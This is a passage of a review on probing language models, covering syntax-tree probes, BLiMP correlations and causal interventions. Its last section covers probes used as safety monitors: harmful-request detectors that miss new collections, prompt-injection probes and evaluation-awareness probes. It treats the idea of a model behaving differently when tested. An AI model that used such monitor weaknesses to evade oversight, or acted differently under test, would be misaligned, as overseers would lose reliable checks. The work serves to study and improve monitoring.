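With just one prepositional phrase between subject and verb, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", the Polar Probe tended to link both "mouse" and "cat" to "moves". Because a tree cannot contain a loop, the wrong link displaces a correct one, particularly the link between the preposition and its noun. The probe produced more wrong trees than correct ones. The main score understates this failure because it counts the subject–verb link as correct even when the probe also links the wrong noun to the verb. The probe did better on BERT-large than on the other two models, probably because BERT-large can use the words on both sides.

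Two further results show that the probe responds to grammatical number as well as to which noun is nearest. It made more errors when the nearest noun had the same number as the subject ("The mouse by the cat moves") than when the numbers differed ("The mouse by the cats moves"). A rule based only on distance would do equally well on both kinds of sentence.

When a model predicts the next word, a matching noun has the opposite effect. Earlier studies found that models assign a higher probability to the correct verb form if the nearest noun has the same number as the subject. The difference makes sense, because a verb form that fits both nouns is easier to predict but doesn't help identify which noun is the subject.

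Diego-Simón and colleagues also gave the main verb the wrong form, as in "The mouse by the cat move". The Polar Probe made more errors on these sentences at every level of nesting. The words and their distances were otherwise the same, so the probe must have been using information about agreement between subject and verb. Agreement is grammatical information, but a probe could use it as a cue without identifying the structure of the sentence.

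As on ordinary text, the predictability of the words to the model had no clear effect on accuracy. In the controlled sentences with one prepositional phrase, accuracy rose slightly when the verb was less predictable and fell slightly when the subject was less predictable.

### What the probes recover beyond closeness

Despite these failures, word distance alone does not explain the probes' scores. Diego-Simón and colleagues compared the probes' trees with trees built from distances between raw activations and with trees built from word positions plus a little random noise. Overall, the probes did much better than both. The raw activations did about as well only on the innermost links in centre embedding and on links at a depth of ten in ordinary text. The researchers attribute the centre-embedding result to the subject and verb being adjacent.

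Hewitt and Manning's figures support the same conclusion. Linking each word to the next finds every link between adjacent words and no others, and this recovers 48.9 per cent of all links. The probe on BERT-large recovers 82.5 per cent. Even if it found every adjacent link, it must also have found at least 33.6 of the remaining 51.1 percentage points, or about two thirds of the links between non-adjacent words. Many of those links are still short, but a rule that links only neighbours would miss them all.

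Chen and Chin tested for information beyond distance with 1,000 sets of three English questions. They trained structural probes on the English Web Treebank and measured the squared distance between the pronoun and the second verb:

| Question | Words apart | Links apart | Probe's distance, compared with the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | 1 | 1 | – |
| What did she think he ate? | 1 | 1 | Smaller |
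| What did she expect him to eat? | 2 | 1 | Larger |

The extra word "to" could explain the increase in the last question, but a change in distance can't explain the decrease in the second, because the distances in the sentence and in the tree stayed the same. Chen and Chin found the same pattern in most layers of all 13 models they tested, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters. The changes were small, usually between 0.1 and 0.3 on a baseline of 2 to 3.

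Chen and Chin explain the decrease with a theory of how clauses divide into units, but simpler explanations are possible. Unlike "him eat", "he ate" has the usual form of a subject and verb, and half of the subjects in the probe's training data are pronouns governed by verbs. A probe trained on such pairs might place "he" and "ate" closer together for that reason. Their intervention on the first verb should rule this out because it leaves the sentence unchanged, but it produced the predicted changes in only 8 of the 13 models. Even under the simpler explanation, the probe would be responding to grammatical form as well as distance.

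### What a controlled English suite can settle

The English suite's controlled sentences are good at showing which cues a probe responds to. They show that one prepositional phrase misleads the Polar Probe and that the grammatical number of the nearest noun matters, neither of which a treebank average could have shown. Controlled sentences could also separate the effects of distance and depth more fully. The suite already includes sentences such as "the grandmas that some engineers loudly carefully and boldly help smile", where fillers lengthen a link inside an embedded clause. Comparing such sentences at several depths and distances would show whether the two effects simply add up.

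The suite does not show whether the model or the probe is at fault. Diego-Simón and colleagues list several possible causes, including that the model represents some structures poorly or in a form that no linear probe can read. They also point out that the probe's training data are strongly skewed towards links between adjacent words. Kunz and Kuhlmann's control makes this skew a plausible explanation, because adding long links to the training data raised accuracy on long links from 46 to 85 per cent without changing BERT-base. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest training probes on controlled sentences, which would test the explanation directly. The test sentences would need different structures from the training sentences, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by learning the generator's patterns.

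A suite of this kind also cannot test whether a model handles crossing dependencies, because a context-free grammar can generate all three structures with the correct links. For example, pairing subjects and verbs in nested order finds every subject in centre embedding but fails on Dutch verb clusters, where the dependencies cross.

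## Whether probe scores predict a model's grammatical behaviour

If a probe's score measures how well a model has learned syntax, models with higher scores should handle grammar better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 language models and found no clear relationship.

### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

The researchers measured grammatical behaviour with minimal pairs, like those in the Dutch BLiMP-NL. These are pairs of almost identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. In English, for example, a model passes if it gives "These casseroles disgust Kayla" a higher probability than "These casseroles disgusts Kayla".

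The two sentences in a minimal pair have to be almost identical because a sentence's probability depends on more than its grammar. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu et al., 2026) gives the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table". It is ungrammatical, but people are more likely to produce it than a long grammatical sentence about a key too rusty for its keyhole. The sentences in a minimal pair have the same length and nearly all the same words, so a difference in probability should come from the grammar.

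The pairs came from BLiMP, an English benchmark that Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues introduced in 2019. A program generated its 67 sets of 1,000 pairs from linguists' templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. Warstadt and colleagues sort the sets into 12 grammatical phenomena. Agarwal and colleagues count 13, because they treat verbs' restrictions on the meaning of their subjects and objects as a separate phenomenon.

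Individual English speakers chose the intended sentence 88.6 per cent of the time, and GPT-2 chose it 81.5 per cent of the time. A model that predicts each word from only the previous four scored 61.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On irregular verb forms, such as "Aaron broke the unicycle" against "Aaron broken the unicycle", this simple model scored 79.5 per cent. A model can therefore choose the intended sentence in some pairs without analysing sentence structure.

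### Three syntax probes and a control

The 32 models have between 14 million and 8 billion parameters and include versions of GPT-2, Llama, RoBERTa and T5. Agarwal and colleagues trained three kinds of probe on Penn Treebank sentences, with dependencies from an automatic parser:

- The structural probe is Hewitt and Manning's, scored by UUAS.
- The orthogonal structural probe replaces the matrix with a rotation followed by a separate scaling of each dimension. Its score is also UUAS.
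- The head-word probe picks the governing word for each word, so its score takes the direction of each link into account.

To reduce the influence of word meaning, the researchers subtracted each word's input vector from its activations. They chose the best probe of each kind for each model by its Penn Treebank score and ran it on the grammatical sentences in BLiMP. Each model then had a probe score and an accuracy on the minimal pairs, and a regression fitted a straight line through the 32 points:

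accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

The slope β₁ is the expected difference in accuracy between models whose probe scores differ by one point. For the structural probe it was 0.133, so a probe score 10 points higher went with an accuracy only 1.3 points higher. The p-value was 0.117, so a slope at least this far from zero would occur about 12 per cent of the time if there were no relationship. The adjusted R² was 0.049, meaning the probe score explained about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

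Even a clear correlation would not have shown that syntax was responsible, because a model with better activations in general might do well on both measures. The researchers therefore trained a control probe on a task unrelated to sentence structure. The probe takes two words with the same part of speech and predicts the distance between their GloVe vectors, which are the same in every sentence. This task differs from Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which use random labels. The control probe's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual distances. The researchers trained it on the layers where the structural and head-word probes had done best.

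| Probe | Slope | p | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

The control predicted grammatical accuracy about as well as the structural probe did. When the researchers put both in the same regression, the structural probe's slope fell to 0.109 (p = 0.214). On the head-word probe's layers, the control was the only significant predictor, though its slope was tiny.

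### Results for separate phenomena

Agarwal and colleagues also ran the regressions separately for each of the 13 phenomena and corrected the p-values for the number of tests. The syntax probes significantly predicted accuracy only for anaphor agreement, as in "Many girls insulted themselves" versus "Many girls insulted herself". The slope was 0.165 for the structural probe (p = 0.019) and 0.173 for the orthogonal probe (p = 0.002), but the head-word probe showed no significant relationship. The structural and orthogonal probes are so similar that finding the effect with both adds little evidence.

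The researchers suspect that the structural probe's link to anaphor agreement is spurious, because the control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms (p = 0.009), which should be unrelated to it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since irregular forms are a matter of individual words, which is what GloVe vectors describe. The control also did not predict anaphor agreement, and the structural probe still did when the regression included both. A better reason for doubt is that anaphor agreement was the only significant result among 13 phenomena and fits no wider pattern. The next closest to significance were binding, which concerns what a pronoun can refer to, and ellipsis. Models with higher probe scores tended to do better on binding (slope 0.398) but worse on ellipsis (−0.421).

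### Finding the decisive link

A probe's overall score includes many links that don't matter for a given pair. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", only one of the six links, between "prints" and "aggravate", determines the verb form. Agarwal and colleagues therefore took four difficult sets, two on subject–verb agreement and two on questions and similar clauses, and checked whether the structural probe found the decisive link. They counted a match if the probe found the link and the model passed the pair, or if both failed. In three of the four sets, most models had a match rate between 40 and 60 per cent.

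A match rate near 50 per cent does not rule out a close relationship between the probe and the model, because the rate also depends on how often each succeeds. In an invented example, the probe finds the link in 50 per cent of sentences and the model passes 90 per cent of the pairs. If the two are unrelated, they match 50 per cent of the time. If the model passes every pair for which the probe finds the link, they match 60 per cent of the time, which is the highest rate possible with these figures. The rate is no higher because the model also passes many pairs for which the probe fails to find the link.

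Another test avoids this problem by comparing the probe's UUAS on the pairs that each model passed with its UUAS on the pairs that the same model failed. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher UUAS on the pairs they passed. But UUAS again counts all the links, and sentences from the same template have much the same tree. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates for low structural diversity, which leaves less variation for this test to compare.

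### What the missing correlation shows

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that recovering syntax with linear probes "does not at all predict" performance on tests of grammatical behaviour. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of only 32 models. Their figures imply a correlation of about 0.28, below the roughly 0.35 needed for significance with 32 data points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.30, so the results are compatible with no relationship, but also with an accuracy gain of 3 points for every 10 points of probe score. The models also aren't independent, since 17 of them belong to the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and T5 families.

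The models' accuracies may also differ too little for probe scores to predict them. Most of the models do well on BLiMP, and the researchers attribute the head-word probe's lack of predictive power to the small spread in accuracy. Some of that spread may come from the scoring method. The researchers added up the words' log probabilities for models that read from left to right, and used an approximation that hides one word at a time for the others. Three of the models are ELECTRA discriminators, which learned to spot replaced words and not to predict hidden ones, so it is unclear how meaningful their probabilities are.

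Undirected trees are a less convincing explanation. The two structural probes don't identify the direction of a link, but the head-word probe does, and its scores predicted accuracy no better. Choosing a verb form requires knowing which noun is the subject, though, and none of the probes labels subjects and objects. A probe that does might predict accuracy better.

The behavioural measure could also be at fault. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* trained probes for grammaticality on sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested them on BLiMP. The probes succeeded on 13.4 per cent of the sets for the smallest model and 94.0 per cent for the best one, and success rose with model size. In the weakest case, the probe picked the grammatical sentence 13.4 points less often than the model's own probabilities did, and in the best case 6.9 points more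 often. Wang and colleagues trained similar probes on ordinary sentences and copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. These probes also beat probabilities on BLiMP, and their scores correlated only weakly with the probabilities. Comparing probabilities may therefore not reveal some of the grammatical information in the activations.

The 32-model study is a good reason not to rank models' grammar by their probe scores, but it doesn't rule out that the models use the syntax that probes find. Every model might represent subjects well enough to choose the right verb form, while some do so in a way that is easier for a linear probe to read. Probe scores would then differ between models even though their accuracy at choosing verb forms was the same. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change either what the model needs or what its activations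 contain.

### Information that a model does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) varied the information networks needed for a task. They trained the networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. A comparison version had the same number of ordinary examples. They then trained probes to predict the tense of new sentences from each network's representations.

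A probe for tense scored 82.93 per cent on one type of network after ordinary training and 82.79 per cent after training in which tense was useless. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Across four types of network and three properties (tense, and whether the subject and the object were singular or plural), probe accuracy never differed by more than 2.7 points between the two versions.

Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers replaced these with random vectors before ordinary training, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.48 to 61.4 per cent in the same type of network. Even with random vectors, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the training data made tense useful.

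They also built an artificial task in which the network only had to compare the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. Networks therefore keep some information just because it was in the input.

The networks were small LSTMs and sums of word vectors, not transformers, and their task was much narrower than predicting words. Tense and number help with word prediction all the time, so it would be hard to build a realistic word-prediction task in which they are useless. The experiments therefore don't show which properties a language model doesn't use.

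### Removing what the probe found

Amnesic probing changes the activations of a finished model. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always choosing the most common label. For a direction w of length 1, the new activation is

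h′ = h − (w · h)w

For example, if h is (3, 2) and w is (1, 0), h′ is (0, 2). The altered activations then go back into the model. If the model's word predictions get worse, it may have been using the property.

Any damage to the activations could make predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. Removing dependency labels from the last layer of BERT-base lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 7.1 per cent, but this meant removing 738 of the 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones lowered accuracy to 12.3 per cent. With almost the whole activation gone, the experiment shows little about dependencies in particular. The evidence for coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) was much stronger: accuracy was 61.9 per cent after targeted removal and 89.7 per cent after random removal.

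Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two more precise methods. For each label, mean projection removes one direction, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE also removes few directions, and it has been proven to erase all the information a linear probe could read. The table gives BERT's accuracy after removal. Before removal, it was 94.1 per cent (94.0 for phrase starts).

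| Property | Method | Directions | Targeted removal | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | Repeated probes, 2020 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Dependency labels | Repeated probes, 2025 | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Dependency labels | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Dependency labels | LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Phrase starts | Repeated probes, 2020 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

In the 2025 repetition of the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal, probably because 779 random directions cover all 768 dimensions and leave nothing, while the probes' directions partly overlap. With the precise methods, random removal does almost no damage. The loss of 7 to 15 points from targeted removal is therefore much better evidence that dependency labels matter to BERT's predictions than the original loss of 87 points, though it is also far smaller.

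However, a probe could tell with 85 per cent accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the most common label, yet removing this information did not make the model worse at predicting words. Across all six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction, though six is a very small sample.

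Accuracy starts so high in these figures because the word BERT had to predict was left visible in the sentence. With the word hidden, accuracy started at 57.7 per cent, and removing phrase starts lowered it to 56.9, compared with 57.5 for random removal. Removing phrase starts from the middle layers had a larger effect than removing them from the last. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and make little use of them by the last.

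The probe's confounds also affect removal. If a probe for dependency labels partly relies on parts of speech, removing the directions it uses also removes part-of-speech information. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8 per cent for dependency labels, so removing the dependency directions had also removed other useful information. The researchers acknowledge that even a full recovery wouldn't prove that nothing else was lost, because the model might use the labels to make up for other losses.

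### Replacing instead of removing

An alternative is to replace one value of a property with another, for example by making a singular subject look plural, and see whether the verb changes. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared such replacements with removal, using BERT and sentences like "the boy with the keys locks the door". They judged each method by two measures. Completeness is how fully the intervention changes the number of the subject, and selectivity is how well it preserves the number of the other noun. Reliability is their harmonic mean:

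reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An intervention that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. No method was reliable in every layer, but replacement was far more reliable than removal.

Canby and colleagues had to use further probes to measure completeness and selectivity, which again raises the question of what information a probe uses. To address the most obvious confound, they trained these probes on data in which the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were independent. A probe that relied on the nearest noun's number would then predict the subject's number poorly.

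In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) object that a probe's boundary between singular and plural may not match the one the model uses. Their method adjusts the activation without a probe, in whatever direction makes "run" more probable and "runs" less probable. This steers a model effectively, but because the method is designed to change the verb, the change is not evidence that the model normally gets the verb from a representation of the subject.

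Distributed alignment search comes closer to such evidence. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes how it takes the activations b and s from two matched sentences and replaces b with

b + (s · a − b · a)a

This copies the second sentence's value along a single direction a into b and leaves the rest of b unchanged. Training chooses a so that the model's prediction switches to the one that fits the second sentence. A flexible method might find such a direction by overfitting, so *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) also trains a control on the same pairs with the labels flipped. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier studies of this kind did not test enough on sentences unlike those in training, which is also the usual weakness of probing studies.

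The direct evidence is mixed for probes that recover syntax trees. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tucker and colleagues in which changing the syntactic information a probe had found altered the model's behaviour in predictable ways, but not consistently across models or probes.

### Redirecting attention from the subject

Transformers contain attention heads, components that pass information from one word to another. Four heads in the smallest GPT-2 consistently connect verbs to their subjects, so they seem to track subjects. Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested these heads in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* by forcing them to connect the verb to the wrong noun.

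Each of their 48 sentences began like "The woman by the window is" and had two possible next words, one that suits the subject ("amused") and one that suits the other noun ("dusty"). They scored the model's preference between the two words on a scale where 1 matches its preference after "The woman is" and 0 matches its preference after "The window is". The average score was 0.94 normally and 0.72 with all four heads directed at "window", so GPT-2 still mostly treated the woman as the subject.

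Timkey and Linzen also redirected random sets of four other heads. These had a larger effect than the subject heads in 12.3 per cent of simulations when the effect was measured on the two chosen words, which is too often to conclude that the subject heads are special. The share fell to 3.5 per cent when the effect was measured on the probabilities of all possible next words, just under Timkey and Linzen's limit of 5 per cent.

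They suggest redundancy as one explanation, since other parts of the network may also carry information about the subject. If so, disabling one source can leave behaviour nearly unchanged even though the model normally uses it. The same could be true of phrase starts in BERT, because that experiment removed only the information a linear probe could read.

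## Probes for harmful requests, test awareness and diagram features

Developers also use probes as monitors, for example to flag harmful requests before a chatbot answers them. A monitor's score has to track the intended property on text unlike its training data, though the probe doesn't have to find information that the model uses. Probes for safety-relevant properties often fail at this because, as with syntax, their positive and negative training examples also differ in other ways.

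### Harmful requests from new collections

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained the probes on the final-layer activation of each request's last token, in seven versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmful requests came from one public collection and the harmless ones from another, such as Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Accuracy was above 98 per cent on held-out requests from the same two collections.

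They then tested the probes on collections missing from the training data. These are some of the results, as percentages correct:

| Model | Harmful requests in training | Same collections | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
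| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

A score of 0.0 on HarmBench means the probe classified every harmful request as harmless. Random guessing would get half of them right, so the probe must have learned a cue that gives the wrong answer on the new data. One plausible cue is the form of the request. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions.

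The choice of threshold may also have contributed. A probe gives each request a number and classifies the request as harmful if the number is above the threshold. If all the numbers are lower on a new collection, the probe can miss every harmful request even though it still ranks them above the harmless ones. Many later studies therefore report AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request gets a higher number than a random harmless one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

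High scores on familiar data didn't require a language model. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, was 84 to 100 per cent accurate on the same collections, and usually above 95. The probes' scores of above 98 per cent therefore don't show whether they detected harm or relied on words, since a probe could have scored that high either way.

### Keeping the phrasing and removing the harm

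To find out what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o "clean" the harmful requests by replacing the harmful words but keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct answer for a cleaned request is "harmless". GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned requests without changing their meaning.

| Test requests | Correct answer | Accuracy (%) |
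|---|---|---|
| Original | Harmful | 98.6–100 |
| Cleaned, same phrasing | Harmless | 8–37 |
| Cleaned, then rephrased | Harmless | 82.7–100 |

In the worst case, a probe flagged 92 per cent of the harmless requests because they were phrased like harmful ones. Changing the phrasing removed most of these false alarms. Two other kinds of probe, logistic regression and a small neural network, also failed on the cleaned requests, with accuracies of about 23 to 30 per cent.

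Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned patterns of phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness. The rephrasing test is incomplete because it includes no rephrased harmful requests, so a probe that classified all unfamiliar text as harmless would also have recovered on the rephrased set. The near-zero scores on HarmBench and AdvBench partly make up for this, since those requests are harmful but phrased differently from the training data.

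The cleaned requests are also rather strange. GPT-4o's instructions were to choose harmless words that sound or look like the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A model may still associate such text with the harmful original, so some of the false alarms could come from the cleaning. The evidence on trigger words avoids this problem because it comes from XSTest, a set of natural harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of these prompts.

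### The model or the training data

Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether each request was harmful, and the models answered correctly 96.5 to 100 per cent of the time. Gemma 3 4B recognised 98.5 per cent of the HarmBench requests, while probes on the same model found at most 29.5 per cent. The poor results on new collections therefore come from the probes or their training data, as the researchers say. The argument is weaker for the cleaned requests, because the researchers asked the models only about the original ones, and a model that relied on alarming words could also do well on those.

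Asking a model about harm may also cause it to work out something it would not otherwise represent. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested this by adding a short instruction after each request, telling the model to classify it, and reading the activation at the end of the instruction. They used 13 collections of requests and tested each probe on a collection left out of its training. With the instruction, probes separated malicious from benign requests better in 22 of 27 combinations of model and collection. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gain was 3.8 AUROC points on a 100-point scale. Telling the model to label requests "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, helped almost as much as telling it to label them "malicious" or "benign".

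An instruction to classify the request makes the information somewhat easier to read, but the probes could rank requests from new collections quite well without it. On HarmBench, the probe for Llama scored 81 without the instruction and 91 with it. These results probably differ from the near-zero accuracies because the training data is broader and the measure doesn't depend on the threshold. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

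*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) more directly separated what the model has learned from patterns in the training data by using pairs of requests on the same topic. One request in each pair asks for something harmful, such as deploying malware, and the other for legitimate work, such as analysing malware after an attack. Probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 on broad test data, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 such pairs. With thresholds chosen on the broad data, they flagged at least 94 per cent of the harmful requests and also 69 to 99 per cent of the harmless ones.

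The probes had, however, picked up more than vocabulary. Classifiers that used only words or letter sequences scored at least 0.976 on the broad data but between 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs, barely above chance.

Schwarz then trained new probes for three of the five models on some of the pairs and tested them on the others. AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. The same probes scored 0.930 to 0.982 on two further sets, of 120 and 217 pairs, that were not used in training. The models had not changed, so their activations must already have contained enough information to tell the requests apart, but the original probes could fit their training data without using it.

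It is less clear whether that information is about harm. Text classifiers trained on the pairs also did well, with AUROCs of 0.865 to 0.955 across four sets. Matching requests by topic removes one confound, but the pairs can introduce another. Language models wrote them, and the harmful and harmless versions evidently contain recurring differences in wording. In a separate comparison on the 70 pairs, Schwarz found that activations added nothing measurable to what the text features predicted.

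Training on varied data also worked. Schwarz fitted some probes on 3,008 requests from 43 categories of harmful and harmless content, without any of the pairs, and these probes scored 0.943 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs. They also used different formulas and a different input format from the original probes, so the varied data may not fully explain the result.

### Matched examples as a remedy

A study of prompt injection shows most clearly what matched training examples do. A prompt injection is text in an email, web page or file that tells an AI agent to do something its user did not ask for. Researchers usually train injection probes on conversations that contain an injection. The positive examples are the moments just after the agent reads the injection, and the negative examples are all the other moments in the same conversations.

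Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, showed that a classifier can pass the usual test for these probes without a language model. Its only inputs were seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. It had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes.

They therefore added two kinds of harmless example to the training data. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection, so its position matches that of the injected example. A "look-alike" is a harmless notice formatted like an injection. The table shows how many harmless examples the probes flagged in new tasks from familiar applications. The figures are medians over six models, and the type of probe was the same throughout.

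| Training data | Clean twins flagged (%) | Look-alikes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57 | 96 |
| Standard + twins | 22 | 89 |
| Standard + look-alikes | 37 | 12 |
| Standard + both | 16 | 9 |

Twins mostly fixed the probe's reliance on position, and look-alikes mostly fixed its reliance on formatting. Neither helped much with the other problem, although look-alikes also reduced false alarms on twins. Researchers therefore need to know which cues a probe may be using before they choose examples to counter them.

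The final probe was also trained on ordinary conversations without injections and on injections without special formatting. It raised few false alarms in applications it had not been trained on, flagging 6 per cent of twins and 10 per cent of look-alikes, compared with 70 and 94 per cent for the standard probe. But at the default threshold it caught only 58 per cent of injections written as plain text, while the standard probe caught 95 per cent. Much of this loss comes from the threshold, because the new probe ranked plain-text injections above their twins more reliably (AUROC 0.85, against 0.78). Kale and Vishwanath point out that, in applications it was trained on, the probe may also have learned the account details that recur in the simulated attacks.

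*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models and applied them to later versions of the same models. In all four model families, the probes ranked requests about as well as they had on the base models. They clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

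In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.999 on 202 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with identical word counts. Length therefore can't explain the scores, but differences in vocabulary still could, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources.

Training examples can also be more varied from the start. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the researchers first asked GPT-4o to write conversations with high or low stakes, but found that the results relied too much on particular words. They then had it start by inventing a wide range of situations, and tested the probes on different data, including real conversations. According to David and Fomin, these probes caught 43 per cent of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of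 1 per cent, compared with about 55 per cent for the best language-model monitor. This is a respectable result because a probe takes far less compute to run than a second language model.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's work on probes that monitor its Gemini models for cybersecurity misuse. The training data include legitimate questions about past security breaches and multi-turn conversations about security that never become malicious. All the test sets contain different kinds of data from the training set.

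### Whether a model registers that it is being tested

If a model behaved differently during tests, the results would be misleading. Researchers have looked for "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use, by training probes to separate benchmark questions from user requests. But benchmark questions also look different from user requests. For example, many are multiple-choice and few user requests are, so a probe could separate the two by format.

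In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the purpose of a prompt (test or ordinary request) independently of its format (benchmark or free). The test questions in benchmark format came from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. The test prompts in free format were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations. The ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and a language model rewrote some of them as multiple-choice questions or word problems.

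The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user requests 113, so a probe could have distinguished them by length. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew the same number of user requests from each range. This gave 1,076 prompts of each kind with similar lengths.

One probe was trained only on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and ordinary requests. The paired probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt, so a prompt's format no longer predicted its purpose. The model was Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns give the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

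| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Single contrast | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Test | Benchmark | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| MuTual opening lines | Test | Free | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| ShareGPT requests | Ordinary use | Free | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewritten ShareGPT requests | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The 94.5 per cent is strong evidence that the single-contrast probe was responding to format. It was not responding to tone, since it classified almost none of the ordinary requests as tests after the language model had rewritten them in an academic style. The 0.0 per cent for MuTual is weaker evidence, because the first line of a dialogue contains hardly any sign of a test, and even a model that recognised tests well might miss it.

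This also casts doubt on the paired probe's score of 100 per cent. If the lines contain no sign of a test, the probe may have learned what MuTual dialogues look like. Its test prompts were a random fifth of the same collections, so it could have reached that score by recognising the source. Length could also have helped, because prompts were matched for length only in the single contrast, and the MuTual lines are shorter than the rest.

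Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests, although both collections are benchmarks. Paired training clearly stopped the probe from relying on format, but the probe may now rely on the identity of the four sources instead. Testing it on benchmarks and user requests from new sources would show whether it does. Devbunova does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

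Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, kept the task text the same and varied only the words around it. He wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six to present it as ordinary use, which gave 36 combinations. For each combination, he subtracted the average activation for ordinary use from the average for tests, and measured how well the resulting direction separated 400 other prompts.

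Earlier studies disagreed about whether this score rises or falls with model size. Noël got both results from the same four Qwen2.5 models by changing the wording. The correlation between score and size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, and was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. Correlations over four models are normally very unstable, but a given wording produced nearly the same trend when he used different halves of the 400 prompts.

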